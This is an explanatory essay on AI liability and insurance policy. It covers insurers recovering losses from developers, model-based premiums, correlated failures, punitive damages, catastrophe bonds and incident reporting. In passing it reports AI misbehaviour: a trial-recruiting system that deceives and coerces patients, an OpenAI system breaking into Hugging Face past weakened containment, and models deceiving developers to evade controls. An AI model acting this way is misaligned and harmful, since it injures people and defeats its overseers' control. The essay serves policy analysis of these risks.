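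Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and benefits if people accept his argument, though he says he did the research before joining and without its funding. He points out that every new risk starts without loss data, and that insurers can test an AI system cheaply before it causes a loss, which they can't do with a nuclear reactor. Nuclear insurers still estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the estimate in a government report at the time was once in 20,000 reactor-years.

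Trout also thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication. According to the report he later led, the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market's. The report also cites a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Neither figure proves that insurers reduced attacks, because an insurer can lower its loss ratio by picking safer customers or charging more, and businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

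He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers sometimes gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety, and that only transparency rules and clearer liability can fix this. But he argues that even crude premiums help, because premiums that rise with a company's size or AI use discourage excessive risk overall. That may be true, but a premium based on revenue gives a deployer no reason to choose a safer model, so it puts little pressure on developers to build one.

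### Premiums that differ by model

If insurers charged more to cover agents built on a riskier model, its developer would lose sales. Suppose that at a typical deployer, agents built on model A cause $20,000 of insured losses a year and agents built on model B cause $10,000. If expenses take 35% of each premium, the insurer charges about $30,800 for A and $15,400 for B. For a deployer that spends $200,000 a year on model A, the difference amounts to a price increase of nearly 8%.

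With 1,000 such deployers, A's developer could lose up to $15.4 million a year in revenue through lower prices or lost customers. This is more than the $10 million of extra losses its model causes, because in this example the insurer's expenses rise with its claims. Nobody has to prove the developer was at fault, and its contracts can't cap the lost revenue.

In practice the pressure would be weaker. A deployer might pay 8% more for a model that did better work. Harm to bystanders would affect the premium only if the deployer was liable for it and insured against it, and the new exclusions may remove that coverage. Uninsured deployers wouldn't see the premiums, although insurers could publish ratings for everyone.

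#### What crash ratings changed

American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, to crash-test cars and publish the results. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. A safety auditor that a developer chooses and pays has more reason to be lenient.

Carmakers seem to redesign cars in response to the institute's ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. They credit much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. Other safety technology and new regulations also arrived in those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

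In 2012 the institute began rating how well cars protect the driver when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Many models did badly at first, and carmakers strengthened them. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. If general progress in engineering had driven the improvements, both sides should have become safer. The gap suggests that the ratings caused the redesigns, and that some carmakers improved only what the test measured. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017.

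This evidence supports published ratings more than it supports different premiums. It also comes from a favourable case, because car buyers care about surviving a crash, whereas an AI model may harm people with no connection to the business that chose it.

#### What a rating for AI models would need

Insurers would first need to record which model, and which version, was involved in each loss. They often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Lloyd's insurers said in a 2025 survey that they collected little data on customers' AI use, according to CSIS. Public incident databases rarely give the cost in dollars. Insurers would also need to know how much customers use each model, because a popular model can cause more losses than a less safe model that few customers use.

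Insurers could pool their information on AI risk. American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used them to write safety practices that earned doctors premium discounts of 15% to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say many people consider the project a major reason. For AI, they favour a shared industry database and compulsory reporting of severe incidents. A July 2026 Illinois law already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

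The harder problem is that models change quickly. Suppose customers use two models equally, and an insurer records 200 claims involving one and 240 involving the other. The second looks 20% worse, but a gap that large could arise by chance slightly more than one time in 20. By the time the insurer had collected enough claims to be confident, the developers might have replaced both models. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest relying heavily on tests, which can measure a model before it causes any losses. Developers could then tune their models to the tests, as some carmakers did with their cars, so insurers would have to keep changing the tests.

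A model's rating would also explain only part of the risk. Two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their permissions, instructions and safeguards. Most proposals therefore price something other than the model. Trout and colleagues want to price each system, and Weil would insure the developer as a whole. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring risk separately for each customer, task and record of an agent's actions. An insurer could still add the model as one factor, as motor insurers consider both the car and the driver.

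No insurer appears to set premiums based on which foundation model a deployer uses. Munich Re and AIUC come closest, because they test each system they insure. A deployer that switched to a safer model might do better on those tests, but developers would notice only if many deployers switched.

### When one fault causes thousands of losses

Since three developers supply most AI deployments, a fault in one model can cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. That should make it easier to pool recovery claims, but it also makes insurers reluctant to cover the losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford one developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Of the AI risks Leung and colleagues studied, they consider only this one a new kind of risk for insurers.

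Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $350,000 loss in a given year. The losses might be independent, or they might all come from a single fault with a 1% chance of occurring.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Most likely result | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Cost in a 1-in-100 bad year | About $6.3 million | $350 million |

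The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs more than 50 times as much money available to survive the bad year. It has to charge for holding that money, so cover becomes expensive or disappears. Real losses would fall in between. Trout and colleagues note that developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most companies building on them keep a backup model from another developer. Switching to the backup model helps during an outage but doesn't restore data that an agent has already deleted.

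For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large-scale failures of upstream models and capping coverage at tens of millions of dollars. This leaves them paying mostly for scattered losses, where each case is different and the deployer often made a mistake. They are trying hardest to avoid losses from large-scale model failures, which are the best suited to pooled recovery.

Reliable recovery from developers could make insurers more willing to cover a shared fault, because it would work like reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy). But at the earlier odds, the insurer in the example could expect to recover only $35 million of its $350 million, possibly years later and before legal costs. The developer would also face claims from every other insurer at the same time. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5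 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Stronger liability would therefore persuade insurers to cover shared faults only if they expected developers to have the money to pay the claims when they arrived.

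## Other ways to make developers bear the cost

Subrogation is least useful when one faulty model causes enormous losses, because insurers are trying hardest to avoid covering those losses. Most rival proposals begin with that case. Several would also make the developer pay from the start, which would remove the need for recovery claims.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do such abnormally dangerous things must pay for the resulting harm, even if they took reasonable care. Negligence law is too narrow for his purposes. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the standard tests,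 but not whether it should have released the model at all.

If courts accepted this argument, the chance of winning (w in the cost-share formula) would rise for insurers as well as victims, because an insurer takes over whatever claim its policyholder has.

Strict liability can't make a developer pay in full for a disaster that bankrupts it or leaves no working courts. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a system recruiting patients for a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay compensation for those injuries and punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe it took by releasing a system that behaves like this.

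Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it beforehand.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total for everyone the system injured.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger risk. If precautions that halve such injuries also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the larger risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average for all the injuries.

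Weil's example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, N is $80 billion. Suppose the system causes $100 million in injuries, including $1 million to one patient. With an average EP, that patient would receive $800 million in punitive damages. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional.

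*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises this constitutional problem and several practical ones. Small harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of N would vary widely. A developer that couldn't tell which precautions would reduce its damages might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead.

The proposal also works only if near misses are common. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion for any one event. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can make developers bear the expected cost of a $20 trillion disaster. If there are only ten, the largest disaster they can cover this way is $200 billion. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that, with only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks.

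Insurers would play little part in this. An insurer that had paid the patient $1 million could recover only that amount. Any damages beyond that would go to the patient, who would have no trouble finding a lawyer.

State and federal lawmakers are considering proposals to limit or expand developers' liability. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would limit developers' liability for events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer must not have acted recklessly and must have published safety reports. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

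### Insurance that developers must buy

Insurance usually makes policyholders less careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall under two conditions. Something must already be making companies too careless, and the insurer must have the means and motivation to correct it, for example by inspecting them or funding safety research.

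Trout finds that the first condition mostly fails for small product accidents, such as a chatbot's bad advice, because the risk of losing customers already pushes companies towards safety, as Polinsky and Shavell argue. This weakens the case for subrogation, because many of the frequent, modest losses that insurers could pool are of this kind. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker when customers can't judge a product's safety, and Trout cites models in which companies then take too little care.

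He thinks insurers have much more to correct when catastrophes harm outsiders. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research also helps competitors that didn't pay for it. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills made them safer.

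Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate that would require a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, and bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers have told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but he expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

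He expects a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million to achieve little. The largest developers would insure themselves, and insurers would spread their attention over many small customers, where Schwarcz and Wolff's criticisms of cyber insurers apply most strongly.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. (He co-founded AIUC, where Trout works.) Nuclear operators already police each other similarly. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how their industry body, after its warnings were ignored, sent them to a utility's board and regulator, and the utility's top two executives lost their jobs.

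A mutual could also make recovery cheaper, because deployers' insurers could settle with one organisation instead of suing each developer. But developers would own the organisation paying the claims. If courts judged negligence by what most developers do, the mutual could save money by keeping developers' safety standards low. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

### Channelling liability to one company

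Nuclear law moves liability in the opposite direction from subrogation. If a reactor has an accident, the operator pays, even if a supplier's faulty part was to blame. Many countries bar victims from suing the supplier, and let the operator recover from the supplier only if their contract allows it or the supplier intended the damage. In the United States, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the supplier too, and an insurer can't claim against its own insured. Under these rules, victims know whom to claim from, and suppliers don't need separate insurance for the same accident.

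India kept a recovery right in its 2010 nuclear liability law, which let the operator claim from a supplier whose equipment was defective. American and French companies built no reactors there under that law, and India removed the provision in December 2025. High costs and local opposition also held back projects, so the recovery right wasn't the only obstacle, but the case shows that suppliers may leave a market instead of making a safer product.

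Trout would make AI developers liable in the way nuclear operators are. For events that cause catastrophic losses, or easily could have, the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap. This sets a, the developer's share of the fault, to 100% and makes a chain of recovery claims unnecessary. The drawback is that a deployer could put a model in charge of a power grid without proper safeguards and owe outsiders nothing. Trout replies that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

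He defends the cap by arguing that raising it far above $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful. Weil thinks a cap like the one in nuclear law makes sense only if liability is meant mainly to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters.

### Spreading the cost of a catastrophe

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, the others pay the rest. Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. Three competitors would cover the other $60 billion, in proportion to how risky each is. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, which together with their ordinary insurance provides roughly $16 billion.

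The threat to A doesn't change, since it loses $40 billion either way. The extra pressure has to come from its competitors, who now have a reason to watch A and share safety tools with it. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, model size and AI revenue. That formula mostly measures company size, so a developer that made its models safer without shrinking would still owe the same share.

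Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a fund and receive high annual payments, but they lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That would have paid for less than half a percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The cover is also expensive, because developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year for an expected annual payout of 2%.

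The safety incentive would come from a surcharge based on an independent rating of each developer. The speed of payment would depend on what triggers it. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Paying as soon as a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system seizing a certain amount of resources, is fast, but the event may not correspond to real damage. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

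For disasters that nobody could pay for, Trout proposes a compulsory government indemnity, with developers paying a fee before each large training run. A regular survey of experts would estimate the risk. Respondents would be rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, to remove the temptation to lie. The fees could fund safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that several developers support.

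The fee works even for human extinction, because the developer pays it in advance. But Trout suggests basing it on computing power, so unless the survey distinguishes between developers, one that trains a safer model of the same size will pay no less. American nuclear indemnity fees had a similar weakness, since they depended only on a plant's maximum output.

| Approach | Effect on the developer's cost share | Speed for victims | Cost to run | In a catastrophe |
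|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subrogation | Depends on all five factors | Fast if insured | Low for simple claims, high if fault is unclear | More claimants share the same assets |
| Strict liability with punitive damages | Raises w, and can push total payments above the actual harm | Slow | High | Relies on earlier near misses |
| Compulsory developer insurance | Protects m against insolvency | Slow if the developer disputes the claim | Premium expenses and inspections | Pays up to the policy limit |
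| Channelling to the developer | Sets a to 100% | Faster, with one defendant | Lower, with fewer disputes | Pays up to the cap |
| Shared liability | Raises m for the industry as a whole | Slow | Low until a disaster | Adds competitors' assets |
| Catastrophe bonds | Adds a surcharge for risk | Fast or slow, depending on the trigger | $5 to $7 per dollar of expected payout | Pays a small, fixed sum |
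| Government indemnity | Replaces the cost share with a fee | Depends on the government | Surveys and an agency | Public money pays |

Shared liability, catastrophe bonds and the indemnity would do almost nothing about a $400,000 loss. For ordinary losses, the main alternatives to today's subrogation are broader strict liability and improved subrogation.

### Repairing subrogation

The following table starts from the pessimistic case, in which the developer's cost share was 0.9%, and shows the effect of various fixes. The last column assumes that insurance covers only 10% of losses, the top of the range that Trout and colleagues cite for cyber losses.

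| Change | Cost share if 87.5% is insured | Cost share if 10% is insured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Insurers must pursue every claim (p = 1) | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Ban on waivers and caps (m = 0.9) | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Presumed defect (w = 0.7) | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Arbitration forum for pooled claims (p = 0.9) | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Ban, presumption and forum together | 20% | 2.3% |
| Automatic reimbursement of 20% | 17.5% | 2.0% |
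| Levy of 20% on all losses, insured or not | 20% | 20% |

Pütz and colleagues proposed **compulsory pursuit** for German motor insurers. In the $400,000 example, this would force the insurer to spend $200,000 on a claim with an expected recovery of $35,000, and its customers would pay for this through their premiums. The chance of winning would also fall as insurers brought weaker claims. A duty to pursue therefore makes sense only once claims are cheap to bring, even though it looks powerful in the table.

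**A ban on waivers and caps** has a precedent in the new European rules, which don't let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person. The ban would also have to cover clauses that make customers reimburse the developer. It would stop a business with a low-risk use from accepting a cap in exchange for a lower price, and wouldn't help an American insurer whose claim fails under the economic loss rule.

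**A presumption of defect** requires the developer, which has the test results, to prove that its model wasn't defective, as the European rules do in some cases. But developers would pay for some losses caused by deployers' mistakes because they couldn't prove those mistakes, and a careless deployer would have a reason not to keep logs that could be used against it. Legislators could limit the presumption to losses where the deployer kept complete logs.

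**An arbitration forum** could make claims cheaper to bring, as it has for motor insurers. If bringing a claim cost $20,000 instead of $200,000, the claim with an expected recovery of $35,000 would be worth bringing. Legislators would have to compel developers to join. The forum would also need powers that motor arbitrators lack, such as ordering a developer to rerun an old version of its model and publishing the results for other insurers to use. Those powers would offset some of the savings.

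**Automatic reimbursement** would avoid arguments about fault. Whenever an insurer paid for a loss involving a model, the developer would repay a fixed share, such as a fifth. Britain's National Health Service does something similar. When it treats people who later receive compensation for their injuries, it charges whoever pays the compensation a fixed tariff instead of proving the cost of each treatment. Developers would still save money by preventing losses, but they would also have to pay their share when the deployer alone was to blame. Insurers would have less reason to question inflated claims, and they and developers would probably argue instead about whether the model was "involved".

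**An adjusted levy** is the only repair in the table that doesn't depend on how much insurance the victims have. It would charge each developer according to its own loss record, unlike the flat US vaccine tax. The best evidence for it is Viscusi and Moore's finding that workers' compensation reduced workplace deaths. Trout expects funds with flat levies, such as the oil spill fund, to create worse moral hazard than any other form of insurance.

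To set the levy, the government would need the same data on losses and usage that insurers would need to rate models. A developer whose customers run hospitals would pay more than one whose customers write advertisements, unless the levy adjusted for the customers' line of work. A fund that collected such a levy and paid victims directly wouldn't need subrogation.

### When nobody can pay

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and insurance, and its model could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution that halves the damage would be worth $500 billion to society if the disaster happened, but nothing to the developer, which goes bankrupt either way. (A precaution that makes the disaster less likely does protect the developer's $100 billion, but that gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have.)

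Recovery claims add nothing here, because victims' own claims already exceed everything the developer has. Insurers would take part of the $100 billion, leaving less for victims without insurance. Some insurers might also fail before paying their customers, and the fast payments would then stop too.

Bankruptcy costs a developer's owners all their future profits as well as its current assets. In a model Trout discusses, this can make a company more careful than the law requires. But the AI industry seems closer to another case in the model, in which a company fears losing to competitors more than being sued and takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take.

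Trout is surprised to conclude that inability to pay isn't the main reason large developers take too little care. He considers a $20 billion judgment, about the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay it, but several AI start-ups probably couldn't. He is unsure about OpenAI, which was growing fast but had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This may be right for a judgment of that size, but it leaves the trillion-dollar case unresolved.

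Weil accepts that liability beyond a company's liquidation value has no deterrent effect. Insurance premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because those would bankrupt the insurer too. He would therefore add shared liability, public backstops and the punitive damages he proposes. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them pay if those assessments are false.

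His other reply is that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. When OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, the weakened safeguards and failed containment were the kinds of failure that a much worse incident would involve. Subrogation of ordinary claims could therefore reduce catastrophic risk even if nobody could recover the cost of a catastrophe. But this depends on which claims insurers bring. Claims over deleted databases might lead developers to make agents ask permission before deleting anything, which wouldn't stop someone from using a model to design a virus.

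### Slower products and hidden incidents

Recovering more from developers could slow the release of useful products. Weil replies that liability holds back a product only when its expected harm approaches its benefits, which is when society should want caution. This would be true if developers and their customers received all the benefits. But if a model speeds up medical research, many of the benefits go to other people, and a developer that pays for all the harm may release too little. Trout cites these wider benefits to justify capping liability.

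Letting insurers recover losses from developers could also encourage AI adoption. CSIS expects the availability of insurance to be a major factor in how quickly American businesses adopt AI, and insurers that recover some of their losses can charge deployers less. Lower premiums would help little, however, if customers then paid for the same losses through the price of the model, along with two sets of insurance expenses, as Geistfeld fears.

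Developers might also move abroad. They would still be liable for harm they cause in countries with strict laws, but Weil admits that victims may struggle to collect from a company with few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

The more a developer has to pay for known failures, the more it gains by keeping them secret. Suppose disclosing a fault would lead to $10 million in claims, and there is a 25% chance that the fault will come out anyway. Staying silent has an expected cost of $2.5 million. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $30 million. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report risks, limits penalties to $1 million.

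A developer could also train its model to avoid small, embarrassing failures without making it much safer. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could eliminate warning shots in this way while doing little about catastrophic risk. The punitive damages he proposes would therefore depend heavily on how closely each injury is tied to catastrophic risk, whereas ordinary recovery claims don't depend on that connection.

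A duty to report incidents before anyone is hurt would help with both problems. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, three of the four triggers for a "critical safety incident" don't require harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Insurers could use such reports as evidence if a similar failure later caused a loss, but this would give developers another reason not to file them.
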